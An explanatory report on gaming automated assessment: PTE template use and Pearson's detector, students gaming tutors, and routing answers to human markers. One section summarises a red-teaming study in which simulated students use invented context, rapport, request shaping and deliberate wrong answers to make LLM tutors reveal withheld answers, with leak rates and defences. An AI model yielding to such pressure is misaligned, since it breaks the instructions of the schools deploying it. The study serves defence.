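The most useful outside study of how people adapt is *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices* (Knoch, Huisman and colleagues, 2020). The researchers interviewed 60 repeat test takers and found that they changed their preparation in response to earlier results. Speaking had the largest number of significant improvements, and some of the strategies behind them were unrelated to the skill being tested.

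Zou and colleagues report that friends with high scores, or coaches, had told many of the candidates that speaking faster could raise their marks. Many candidates also practised by talking to voice recognition systems such as Google's, to get an idea of how a machine would process their speech.

The study had no comparison group, so the effect of these tactics can't be separated from that of ordinary practice. Hughes and Clesham also cite it among the academic studies that Pearson funded, so it is less independent than it looks.

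It isn't clear how many of the tactics work. Hughes and Clesham mention coaches who told candidates to imitate a British accent, speak robotically or repeat only part of a sentence, and attribute this advice to false beliefs about the software. Some of the candidates Zou and colleagues interviewed, however, reported higher scores after they learned to talk without pausing and changed the quality of their voice, but neither paper measured the effect of the tactics.

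### Pearson's detector

In 2022, after more than five years of research, Pearson added a template detector to the essay task and the two speaking tasks described above. The detector depends on a list of known templates. For essays, software compared many real answers and extracted the passages they shared. Researchers then removed ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion", which a good essay needs, and traced every remaining template to a preparation website or forum. For speaking, people compiled the list by hand. The same templates appeared in answers to many different questions, so candidates were evidently memorising all-purpose texts rather than answers to leaked questions.

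Samant and colleagues explain how an essay detector can use such a list. The detector first cuts each template into shorter pieces, because candidates mix pieces from several templates. It then moves through the essay a few words at a time and compares each run of words with those pieces and with the wording of the question. It also counts near matches, so changing a few letters or words doesn't hide the source.

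The detector computes six features from these matches: the number and percentage of words that don't come from a template, that don't come from the question, and that come from neither. Words that come from neither are presumably the candidate's own. For example, if 200 words of a 250-word essay match templates and another 20 repeat the question, the candidate wrote only 30 words, or 12%. If an honest candidate wrote an essay of the same length with 30 words of stock phrases and 20 from the question, the figure would be 80%.

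A classifier trained on human judgements uses the features to estimate the probability that the essay relies heavily on templates. Samant and colleagues chose this design over fine-tuning a model such as BERT because a fine-tuned model tends to learn the particular templates in its training data. Because the templates are kept in a separate list, Pearson can add a new one without retraining anything.

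The detector in live use also checks whether the answer is coherent. It produces a gaming score from 0 (no evidence of gaming) to 1 (significant evidence). Under the 2022 system, any answer scoring above a fixed threshold automatically received a mark of zero. Pearson set the threshold high to avoid punishing honest candidates, which let more templates through. Hughes and Clesham don't give the threshold's value.

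### How accurate the detector is

Before letting the detector give zeros, Pearson had two people independently judge a sample of answers without seeing the gaming score. An answer counted as a false positive if the detector flagged it but both people considered it honest.

| | Essays | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Both people gave the same verdict | 1,530 | 823 |
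| The two people disagreed | 470 | 177 |
| False positives among the agreed answers | 16 | 0 |

Hughes and Clesham report that reviewers who looked more closely at the 16 essays found large amounts of known template text in every one, and conclude that the detector was right each time. That conclusion is open to doubt because Pearson's markers normally treat an answer as gamed only if it also fails to address the question in the candidate's own words, and Hughes and Clesham give no evidence on whether the 16 essays did. The reviewers also knew that the detector had flagged these essays, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

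The check also leaves out every answer on which the two people disagreed, nearly a quarter of the essays. A wrong zero is most likely in these borderline cases. Hughes and Clesham also do not report how many answers the detector flagged in total or how many templates it missed, so it may have had no false positives only because it flagged very few answers.

Samant and colleagues do report that their version missed some templated essays. They trained it on 213 essays and tested it on 106 others, 55 of which human markers had labelled as heavily templated. It flagged 32 of those 55 and none of the other 51, so its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 100% and its recall (the share of heavily templated essays it found) was 58.2%. Some of the 23 missed essays contained less template text than the ones it caught, while others used templates that weren't on the list.

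The detector raised no false alarms on the 51 essays used to test for them, but a sample that small is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 6%. Precision would also be lower in a real exam, where presumably far fewer than half of the essays are heavily templated. If 5% of essays are heavily templated and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

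### Why detection wears off

After Pearson released its first model, the share of essays the model flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had switched to new templates. Recent answers supported this, as did social media posts in which influencers and forum members discussed how the "algorithm had changed". Pearson added templates from the web to its list and developed software to find new ones in candidates' answers. Detections jumped after each new release, then declined again as word spread.

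Detections can fall because candidates give up templates or because they switch to ones the detector doesn't list. If 10% of candidates use templates and the detector catches six in ten of them, it flags 6% of essays. That figure would drop to 3% if half of the users gave up templates, or if they all kept using them but half of those who had been caught switched to unlisted ones. Pearson inspected recent answers and found that at least some candidates had switched. But the company removed the percentages and dates from its published graph, so outsiders can't work out how many switched or how long each update stayed effective.

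Pearson's one lasting advantage is that it sees everyone's answers. The more candidates use a template, the easier it is to find by comparing answers. A coach who gives a private template to a few students is much harder to detect, but fewer people benefit.

The updates seem to have changed what coaches recommend. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly warn that a template isn't enough, and that candidates must address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. If this advice is right, using a template now takes more of the skill the test is meant to measure. The coaching company E2 Language advertises speaking lessons based on "language skills – not templates". *PTE Templates*, from the coaching site Vision Language Experts, discusses whether templates still work after Pearson's changes of August 2025, so candidates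 evidently still ask.

A model developed by Pearson's own researchers missed four in ten heavily templated essays, and detection declined after every release. Pearson therefore goes too far in *What strategies improve English test performance?* when it assures candidates that the test doesn't reward tricks and that scores don't reflect the use of templates.

### Adding human markers

Human markers are not especially good at recognising templates. In a separate exercise, two people judged whether each of 4,000 essays contained template text, and they agreed on 77.25% of the essays, with a kappa of only 0.446.

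Markers disagree partly because they differ in how much borrowed text they tolerate, and partly because a template is hard to recognise the first time. Samant and colleagues explain that a marker who meets an unfamiliar template often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after seeing nearly the same words in later essays. By then the marker has already scored the first essay. Two equally careful markers can therefore disagree about an essay because only one has seen its template before.

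In response, Pearson announced in 2024 that people would score the content of all answers to the two speaking tasks, picture description and lecture retelling, alongside the software. The detector gives the marker one of three labels: significant evidence of gaming, some evidence, or little to none. Pearson had consulted its markers, who preferred a short label to a detailed list of measurements. If the human and automated content scores differ at all, a senior marker decides.

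The label shows the marker how closely the answer resembles thousands of others, which no individual could work out alone. The marker can then judge whether the candidate has answered the question in their own words. This judgement matters most for answers below the threshold for an automatic zero, which the detector had to let through when it worked without markers. Pearson also plans to use the markers' decisions to improve the detector. But if markers usually follow the label, their decisions will partly repeat what the detector already found, and training on them will help less than Pearson hopes.

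A new template could still get past both the detector and the human marker. The detector would report little or no evidence because the template isn't on its list, and the marker, who hasn't seen it either, might be reassured by that label. If both then gave the same content score, no senior marker would look at the answer.

In August 2025 Pearson extended double marking to seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. When the two scores differ, a second person makes the final decision. Almost all candidates still get their results within two days. The page doesn't mention whether markers see the detector's labels on all seven types.

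Two of the seven are new speaking tasks, in which candidates respond to an everyday situation or summarise a group discussion. Hughes and Clesham had called for tasks that are harder to answer from memory, but warned that motivated candidates would eventually learn to game those too.

Human markers score only content, and software alone still scores fluency and pronunciation. Pearson says this protects against bias over accents, and many candidates may welcome it, since 81% of those in Barrow's survey considered AI scoring more objective than human scoring. But the repeat candidates in the study by Knoch and colleagues worked on speed and pronunciation, and double marking of content does not check whether such tactics inflate fluency and pronunciation scores.

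### What Pearson's trial can show

Pearson compared the old and new methods in a 2024 field test with 998 people. Hughes and Clesham calculated each person's speaking score twice, once with automated scoring and detection alone and once with human scores for content added. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.95.

We can learn very little about gaming from a high correlation between old and new scores, because we would expect one whether the new method catches all the templates or none. Suppose 1% of candidates use templates, human marking takes 20 points off each of their scores, and nobody else's score changes. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation would be about 0.99. If human marking missed every template, it would be 1.

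The result also does not support Hughes and Clesham's claim that human marking won't affect candidates who give genuine answers. With a standard deviation of 15 under both methods, a correlation of 0.95 means the differences between people's old and new scores have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. If few people in the trial used templates, most of these changes must have been to honest candidates' scores. The new scores may well be more accurate, but a change of that size can move someone across a visa threshold.

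People in the trial may have had little reason to game the test. Barrow notes that participants in another 2024 study of the revised test couldn't use their results in applications. If that was also true of the trial's 998 participants, the trial included few of the people the new system was meant to catch. The markers also couldn't see the detector's labels, so the trial didn't test whether the labels help markers recognise unfamiliar templates.

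Nearly all of these figures come from Pearson, which has a commercial interest in a trustworthy test. Nobody outside the company seems to have published an evaluation of the detector or the double marking.

A later change in Australia's visa rules may not be independent evidence, because Pearson had itself compared PTE with IELTS, a rival test. From 7 August 2025, the minimum PTE score for Superior English rose from 79 to 88 in speaking and 85 in writing, but fell to 69 in listening and 70 in reading, according to Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic*. The required IELTS scores stayed the same, according to IDP, one of that test's owners. In Pearson's comparison of 1,522 people who took both tests, a PTE speaking score of 79 matched only a 7.0 on IELTS, and matching an 8.0 took at least 88 (Pearson, 2025).

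The requirements rose in the two skills where candidates can use templates, as they would if gaming had inflated those scores. But the participants in this study couldn't use their PTE results, so they had little reason to game the test. The revised test also had new tasks and new scoring, and the two tests may give the same honest speaker different scores. Pearson doesn't mention gaming in its explanation of the new requirements.

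## Getting a tutor to do the work

Students exploit a tutor when they get the answer, or a mark for completing the task, without learning what the task was meant to teach. They may gain only some free time, because the tutor is there to help them learn, whereas a candidate who uses a template to get a high score on the Pearson test gains something valuable, such as points towards a visa.

Who this harms depends on what the progress counts for. An adult who clicks through exercises in a course taken for pleasure misleads nobody and only misses the lesson. If a school counts completed exercises towards a grade, the student gains marks and the teacher gets a false picture of what the class knows. The student is often harmed too, because the exam covers the same material and must be taken without the tutor.

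### Clicking through hints and guessing

In a rule-based tutor, a student can click through the hints until the last one gives the next line of the solution, then copy it. A student can also guess systematically, by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number, or by ticking every box in turn.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) measured how common this was in a mathematics tutor and how it related to learning. The researchers studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five American classrooms, during two lessons on drawing scatterplots. An observer watched students one at a time from the corner of an eye, for 20 seconds each, and noted what each was doing. The order was fixed so that dramatic behaviour wouldn't draw extra attention. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student.

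Seventeen students (24%) gamed the tutor at least once. Students spent 3% of their time gaming it and 11% chatting about something else, but gaming was the only misbehaviour that was statistically significantly correlated with scores on the test after the lessons (−0.38). The correlation for chatting was −0.19, which could be due to chance.

The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on that test, and the 53 who never gamed averaged 78%. But the frequent gamers had also known much less at the start, averaging 8% on an earlier test, compared with 49% for those who never gamed. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 students who never gamed and had started about as low, at 7%. Those students reached 68%, still 24 points more than the gamers, though with only eight gamers a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

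These numbers rest on very few sightings. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, so the observers must have seen most of the 17 students gaming only once. With eight observations per student, a single sighting came to 12.5%, enough to class a student as a frequent gamer. Such crude measurement usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so it doesn't account for the result, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

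It is also unclear why a small amount of gaming is associated with so much less learning. Baker and colleagues suggest that some students may care about finishing rather than understanding, and so learn less even when they aren't gaming. Alternatively, students may game the steps they find hardest, where they have the most to learn. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because the students who gamed often didn't chat or daydream more than the others.

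Later research found gaming in other tutors too. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40% of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system. According to *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, other studies have linked gaming to lower scores on state tests and lower college enrolment, and gaming is associated more with frustration than with general disengagement. These are also correlations, and a struggling student might both game more and do worse in later years for the same reasons.

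Many rule-based tutors let students move on only after enough correct answers on the first try, which should make guessing pointless. However, Baker and colleagues point out that the tutor eventually runs out of problems and repeats old ones, whose answers the student has already seen. Teachers also reported moving slow students to the next lesson to keep them with the class. A patient student can therefore complete the course without learning the material.

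### Detecting gaming in a tutor's logs

Developers first tried to make gaming harder for everyone. They replaced answers on demand with several levels of hints, removed the last hint, or added a delay between hints. Baker and colleagues warned that such changes could start an arms race and would hinder honest students, including many weak ones who use hints well. They recommended that the software detect gaming as it happens and respond only to the students doing it.

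A detector works from the tutor's log, which records the time of every answer and hint request. A student who opens four hints in five seconds can't have read them, while one who spends half a minute on each probably has. A student who knows the material also answers quickly, so a detector has to consider errors and hint requests as well as speed. Developers typically train a classifier on logs from lessons in which observers noted who was gaming. They can then run it on logs from lessons that nobody watched. Baker and Gowda (2010), in *An Analysis of the Differences in the Frequency of Students’ Disengagement*, used detectors this way to compare an urban, a rural and a suburban high school.

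Students could presumably evade a detector by pausing before each click. But that would use up the time they were trying to save, so even then the detector makes gaming the tutor less attractive.

Digital Promise's *How to Recognize and Address Gaming the System* lists three responses that Baker recommends when the software catches a student gaming, which are alerting the teacher, giving the student more work, and explaining why gaming harms learning. Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System* reports that a response by Baker, based on the material the student had gamed through, halved the frequency of gaming.

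Less gaming doesn't necessarily mean more learning. In their first study, Baker and colleagues raised the possibility that gaming is only a symptom of a student's general approach, in which case preventing it might not affect learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on mathematics practice, gives some reason to take this seriously. It found that a mastery rule led more students to get three answers in a row right but didn't by itself improve their results on a later test. Combining the rule with an AI tutor produced the most encouraging results, but those gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned exercises the students had practised.

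### Persuading a language model to give the answer

A tutor built on a language model has no final hint to click through to, but a student can try to argue it into giving the answer. Researchers call it answer leakage when such a tutor reveals a solution it was told to withhold. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested how easily this happens when the student wants only the answer.

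They used 240 word problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions, with 60 at each of four difficulty levels. The tutor's prompt contained the problem, the correct answer, and instructions to guide the student without ever revealing the answer. They also warned the tutor in the prompt that the student would use persuasion, including begging, false reasoning and pretending to be stuck. A second language model played the student.

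The main tests covered six open models. Three were general-purpose: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. The other three, TutorRL-7B, MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM, were further trained to teach.

In the first test, the student's messages came from a fixed set the researchers had written in advance, so they did not depend on the tutor's replies. Each dialogue used one kind of pressure. The table gives the share of dialogues in which the tutor revealed the answer, averaged over the six models.

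| Kind of pressure | What the student does | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual manipulation | Invents facts or circumstances that seem to justify giving the answer | 74% |
| Interpersonal influence | Appeals to trust and rapport | 67% |
| Request shaping | Makes the answer look like a reasonable part of some other request | 66% |
| Intentional wrong answer | Gives a false answer to provoke a correction | 64% |
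| Direct request | Demands the answer | 50% |
| Emotional threat | Expresses distress or urgency | 47% |

Models varied widely around the average for direct requests. Qwen-32B leaked the answer in 6% of dialogues and Llama-8B in 11%, but the other four did so in 58 to 80%. A developer who tested only direct requests would conclude that Qwen-32B was nearly safe, yet it leaked the answer in 71% of dialogues when the student invented a context. Students' false answers are hard for any tutor to handle because correcting mistakes is part of its job.

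Extra training in teaching gave no clear protection. TutorRL-7B leaked in 75% of these dialogues, the same share as the ordinary Qwen-7B, although it took longer to do so.

### Why one tutor leaked in 4% of dialogues and 70% of others

Writing student messages by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model play the student. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen-7B, which they told to do everything it could to extract the answer. They gave it examples of blunt demands, distress and wrong answers, and let it respond to the tutor. As the tutor, Qwen-32B gave away the answer in only 4% of these dialogues.

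The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen-7B on simulated conversations about 1,000 other problems, in which the student's messages were prewritten and used all six kinds of pressure. The same tutor, with the same instructions, leaked in 70% of dialogues with this trained student.

The 4% leak rate was so low mainly because the untrained student stated the correct answer itself in 75% of dialogues, which ended the conversation before the tutor had given anything away. The tutor leaked in about 16% of the remaining dialogues. The trained student gave the answer itself only 3% of the time, so its comparable figure is 72%. The difference is smaller but still very large.

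Zhao and colleagues explain that the untrained student tended to cooperate and solve the problem with the tutor's hints. That may be only part of the explanation, because the student's prompt contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to mention it, and the student may sometimes have just repeated it. But with Qwen-7B as the tutor, the student gave the correct answer on 78% of the easiest problems and 47% of the hardest. We wouldn't expect difficulty to matter so much if the student had only been repeating its prompt.

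Success also depended on which tactics the student was trained to use. A student trained only on demands, distress and wrong answers got the answer from Qwen-32B in 24% of dialogues, while one trained only on the three persuasive methods got it in 74%. Both learned by imitating prewritten messages rather than from their own successes, so a determined user might succeed more than 74% of the time.

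The prewritten messages may be a bigger worry for schools than the trained student. They worked on Qwen-32B in 46% of dialogues, even though they weren't adapted to its replies. Students could share such messages as easily as they shared the keyword trick on Edgenuity, and reuse them on many problems.

### How the researchers counted leaks

A simple program flagged every message that contained the digits of the correct answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then judged whether each flagged message really gave the answer away. On 30 tutor messages that people also judged, average agreement was high (kappa 0.81), but 30 messages are too few to show how often the model makes rarer mistakes.

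This method counts a leak only when the tutor gives the final answer, but a tutor can do most of the work without giving it. In one of the paper's examples, a man catches 8 fish, then 12 more than that, then 60% more than in the second round. The simulated student worked out that the second catch was 20 and asked for the total. The tutor listed all three catches, 8, 20 and 32, and asked the student to add them up. It had done the hardest step, the percentage, but by the researchers' definition it didn't leak anything until its next message, when the student asked again and the tutor did the addition.

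The same gradual disclosure is an even bigger problem in programming. In another test with Qwen-7B as the tutor, the trained student obtained a complete working program in 88% of dialogues. The tutor often began with guiding questions, then gave an outline, then wrote pieces of code and joined them together. The leakage rate was also 88% on multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, so the trained student's methods weren't specific to mathematics.

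### Reasoning first, or checking each reply

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences. In one, the tutor writes out how it should guide the student, in a separate field, before writing its message. In the other, a judge checks each reply for the answer before the student sees it, and another model rewrites any reply that contains it. The table shows the percentage of dialogues in which the answer leaked. The last three columns use the trained student.

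| Tutor | Untrained student | Prewritten messages | Trained student | Tutor reasons first | Replies checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 10 | 40 | 34 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen-7B | 14 | 75 | 82 | 38 | 61 |
| Qwen-32B | 4 | 46 | 70 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen-72B | not tested | not tested | 80 | 8 | 8 |

Both defences worked very well except on Qwen-7B, which still leaked in 38% of dialogues when it reasoned first and in 61% when a judge checked its replies. Model size doesn't fully explain how much a model leaked, because Llama-8B is about as small as Qwen-7B and leaked far less, and Qwen-72B without a defence leaked more than Qwen-32B.

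Checking may have failed on Qwen-7B because of the rewriting rather than the detection. The paper's notation suggests that the same judge checked the replies and counted the leaks. If so, the judge could recognise every leak it counted, and those answers must still have been in the replies after rewriting. The results would also overstate how well the defence works, because a disclosure the judge missed would pass the check and not be counted as a leak.

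The defences also helped outside mathematics. With the trained student and Qwen-7B as the tutor, having the tutor reason before replying reduced leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions, well below the mathematics figure, and from 88% to 41% in programming, close to it. Having a model check replies still left leakage at 61% on multiple-choice questions, the same as in mathematics. A person could check the replies instead, but someone would have to be available for every conversation.

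Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, against the trained student. With no added defence, it leaked the answer on 11 of the 240 problems (4.58%). In at least one other dialogue, its reply placed the answer between 9 and 11. The researchers didn't count this as a leak because the tutor hadn't stated the number, but it leaves very little to work out if the answer is a whole number. Persuasion is therefore probably a much smaller risk for a school that uses a strong model than the results for open models suggest, though the tutor may still give too much help.

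No real students took part in any of these tests. Students might do worse than the trained model because they get bored, or better because they can learn a particular tutor's habits and share them. The experiment also didn't measure the quality of the hints. A tutor that refused every message would have had a perfect score despite being useless, so the table doesn't show how the defences affect honest students.

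Getting an answer out of a tutor also takes effort. When Qwen-32B leaked the answer to the trained student, it took nearly 11 messages on average. Many students could solve a short word problem faster themselves. Extraction is most worthwhile for long tasks, such as programs and essays, and for students who don't know how to start.

### An open and a guarded tutor in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. (The figures here come from the working paper. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.) The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems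 without any help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes worked with their books and notes as usual. Others had laptops with an open tutor, GPT-4 with a short prompt telling it to help the student and follow the student's instructions. The rest had a guarded tutor, also based on GPT-4, whose prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes and how to respond to them, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Staff in the room made sure nobody opened other websites.

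| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open tutor | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students who practised with the open tutor scored about 50% higher on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high on the practice problems as those without AI, and about the same on the exam. The figures for each tutor are the average for students who used books and notes plus the tutor's estimated effect.

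The reason may be that the students' most common message to the open tutor was a request for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students scored lower on the practice problems it tended to get wrong, and its arithmetic errors lowered their scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. High-school students can usually spot an arithmetic error if they read the solution, so they had probably copied it without checking. The tutor's reasoning errors also had no clear effect on students' scores on similar exam problems, as we would expect if they hadn't absorbed the reasoning.

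The open tutor raised practice scores by about 14 points and lowered exam scores by about 5, so it increased a student's combined mark whenever practice counted for more than roughly 28% of it. A student who cared only about that session's mark could have been right to copy, despite learning less. Students with the open tutor didn't believe they had learned less than the others, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

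The guarded tutor prevented the harm but didn't make practice scores reliable. Its students scored 65% in practice and 32% on similar problems minutes later, so a teacher who graded practice alone would have overestimated them by more than the students who had the open tutor. This could happen without the tutor giving away the answer, because its prompt allowed a hint to include the next step and required the tutor to confirm whether an answer was correct. A student could collect steps one at a time, or keep guessing as in a rule-based tutor, although the equation of a line is much harder to guess than a tick box. Honest use of good hints would also raise practice scores, and the averages can't distinguish it from these exploits.

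The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the tutors came from the guard, because the guarded tutor also had the right solution in its prompt, while the open one was wrong about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students who copied from an open tutor today would get much better practice scores, but there's little reason to think they would learn more.

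### How often students try

Bastani and colleagues also classified a conversation as superficial if the student even once asked for the answer or merely repeated the question. Only a small share of conversations with the open tutor had no such message, compared with a substantially larger share with the guarded tutor. Over the four sessions, users of the guarded tutor increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves. Many students evidently stopped asking for the answer when it didn't work, though others kept asking at least once per session.

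Students working at home don't need to get around an AI tutor's restrictions on giving answers, because an ordinary chatbot will usually solve the problem on the first request. Field data from 2026 mostly concern students using ordinary chatbots this way.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten years of records, with 3.2 million learning interactions, from ALEKS, a mathematics program that chooses topics according to what each student has mastered. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They found that students had begun to finish faster on problems written out in words, which are easy to paste into a chatbot. In high-school and college algebra, the average time fell by more than 20%. FutureEd, an education think tank, notes that the researchers inferred AI use from such changes rather than observing it, and that the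 study hasn't yet passed peer review. But the change disappeared when someone supervised the students, which is hard to explain if they had become quicker at mathematics.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study from central China, found that about 80% of students who used AI finished their homework exceptionally quickly and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing the work. The data cover more than 26,000 students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. Scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18 and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The losses were concentrated among the students who finished quickly with high marks, while AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students lost little.

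The 80% figure covers only students who use AI, and it describes AI in general rather than tutors told to withhold answers. It is therefore weak evidence of how often students would press such a tutor for answers if they couldn't get them elsewhere. It does suggest that most students who can get the answer without doing the work will take it, even with an important exam ahead.

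## Sending doubtful answers to human markers

A person reading every answer would notice many of the tricks described so far, but paying for that would use up much of the money automated grading saves. Routing is a compromise in which the AI grader scores every answer and people mark only some, usually those the AI is most likely to have got wrong.

To select them, the grader produces each score with a confidence, an estimate of the chance that the score is right. On the anaemia question, a classifier might report 97% confidence that one student mentioned energy production and only 55% that another did. If the school has set the threshold at 85%, the first verdict stands and the second answer goes to a human marker, whose decision replaces the grader's. Many systems also send human markers unusual answers, such as those with hardly any words from the grader's training data.

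### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the grader's confidence, e the cost of a wrong score, h the cost of a human mark, and q the chance that the human marker is wrong. Keeping the grader's score has an expected cost of (1 − p)e, and sending the answer to a person costs h + qe. Sending it is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - q - \frac{h}{e}$$

If a human mark costs $2, a wrong score costs $20 and human markers are wrong 5% of the time, sending an answer to a human saves money on average when the AI's score is less than 85% likely to be right. This threshold drops to 55% for a practice quiz where a wrong score costs $5, and rises to 93% for an exam where it costs $100.

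Nobody can measure exactly how much harm a wrong score does, so developers often use other methods to set the confidence threshold below which an answer goes to a person. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system whose developers tried thresholds on a separate set of marked answers and chose one that kept the grader's errors within a limit. A school can also decide what share of answers it can have people mark. This fixes the workload, but the number of remaining errors then depends on the AI grader.

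The formula works only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that about 90% of the scores given with 90% confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant that developers choose using human-marked answers. If a classifier is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, dividing by about 2.1 lowers the 99% to 90%. For a yes-or-no verdict, this changes the confidence figures but not how the answers rank by confidence.

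### Training a model to defer

A single confidence threshold ignores that human markers also find some answers hard. Suppose an AI grader has 70% confidence in its score on each of two answers. The first is full of spelling mistakes, but human markers can easily understand it and would score it correctly 95% of the time. The second is so ambiguous that they would score it correctly only 60% of the time. A threshold of 85% sends both answers to a person, even though the grader is more likely than a person to score the second correctly.

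Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to take this into account. The model chooses between the possible scores and one extra option, "defer", and it learns from answers for which the developers know both the correct score y and the score m that the marker gave. For each answer x, training minimises

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log P(\text{defer} \mid x)$$

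The first term rewards the model for giving the correct score. The second rewards it for deferring to the marker, but only when the marker was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, training on both terms produces the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the marker is more likely than the model to be right.

The data for this is difficult to get in grading because the correct score is itself a human judgement. Developers would need a panel of experts to decide the correct scores and ordinary markers to score the same answers independently. They would also have to repeat some of that work when the markers change.

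### How much routing improves accuracy

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested routing by confidence on three sets of short answers. The system scored 35 to 65% of the answers itself, with a kappa of at least 0.80, and sent the rest to people. Kappa was 0.347 higher on the answers it kept than on those it sent to people, so its confidence separated easy answers from hard ones.

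Part of that gap may come from how kappa works. A grader tends to be most confident about answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, and the same errors give a higher kappa when the true scores are far apart. Even so, the result suggests that a school could save between a third and two-thirds of its marking and still score ordinary answers well.

Sending doubtful answers to human markers only helps if people are right where the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this for a different task, checking whether AI-written statements were true. Combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than either the AI or the people alone.

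The gain was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected judgements from more than 420 people on a wider range of tasks. Choosing between the AI's answer and the human one for each item, based on their calibrated confidence, was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the items, so even perfect choices would have gained only 8.9 points. Trained markers with a rubric may add more than these participants did, but a school shouldn't assume that they will.

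### Why confident exploits get through

Developers estimate both the accuracy and the confidence of an AI grader from honest answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. Suppose an essay grader calculates a number from an essay's features and rounds it. An honest essay that comes out at 3.52 could easily be a 3 or a 4, so confidence is low. If a student pads the essay until it comes out at 5.0, it is as far as possible from any border, so the grader gives it the wrong score with high confidence.

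For example, suppose 10,000 people each submit an answer, and 100 of them use a trick that makes the AI grader confidently give too high a mark. The grader also gives the wrong score to 990 of the 9,900 honest answers. The school sends the 20% of answers the grader is least confident about to human markers, who always mark correctly.

| | Answers | Wrong scores before routing | Wrong scores after routing |
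|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, low confidence (sent to people) | 2,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Honest, high confidence | 7,900 | 290 | 290 |
| Exploit, high confidence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **1,090** | **390** |

Sending doubtful answers to human markers corrected 71% of the honest errors but none of the exploits, whereas a random sample of 2,000 answers would have included about 20 of the exploits. As a result, exploits rose from 9% of the wrong scores to 26%. The school could send twice as many answers to markers and still catch no exploits if they are all in the half of answers that the grader is more confident about.

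The problem can persist even if the grader learns from its markers. Raikote and colleagues' system learns from teachers' corrections, but teachers correct only the answers sent to them. It would therefore get steadily better at grading doubtful honest answers but learn nothing about a trick that it scores confidently. A model trained to defer to human markers has the same weakness unless its training data include the trick.

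Sending doubtful answers to human markers can also help students who are testing the grader for weaknesses. If the grader returns scores within seconds and human markers take a day, an instant high score shows a student that the trick worked and nobody read the answer. A school can prevent this by releasing all the scores together, though students would then have to wait for feedback.

### Other reasons to send an answer to a person

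An AI grader can be confident and wrong, so schools need reasons besides low confidence to send an answer to a person. One is a warning from separate software that looks for gaming, such as Pearson's template detector or a guard model. This software can catch tricks even when the grader is confident, but only tricks that resemble the ones it was built to find. Users can switch to other tricks, as candidates for the Pearson test seem to have done.

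Some measures of confidence would catch a wider range of tricks. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* mentions the Trust Score, which is based on how close an answer is to marked answers with the same score and to those with other scores. Developers can similarly flag answers that are far from everything in the training data. This should catch strings of random letters and perhaps essays like BABEL's. A prober would then stay close to ordinary answers, for example by adding a few keywords to an honest but weak answer.

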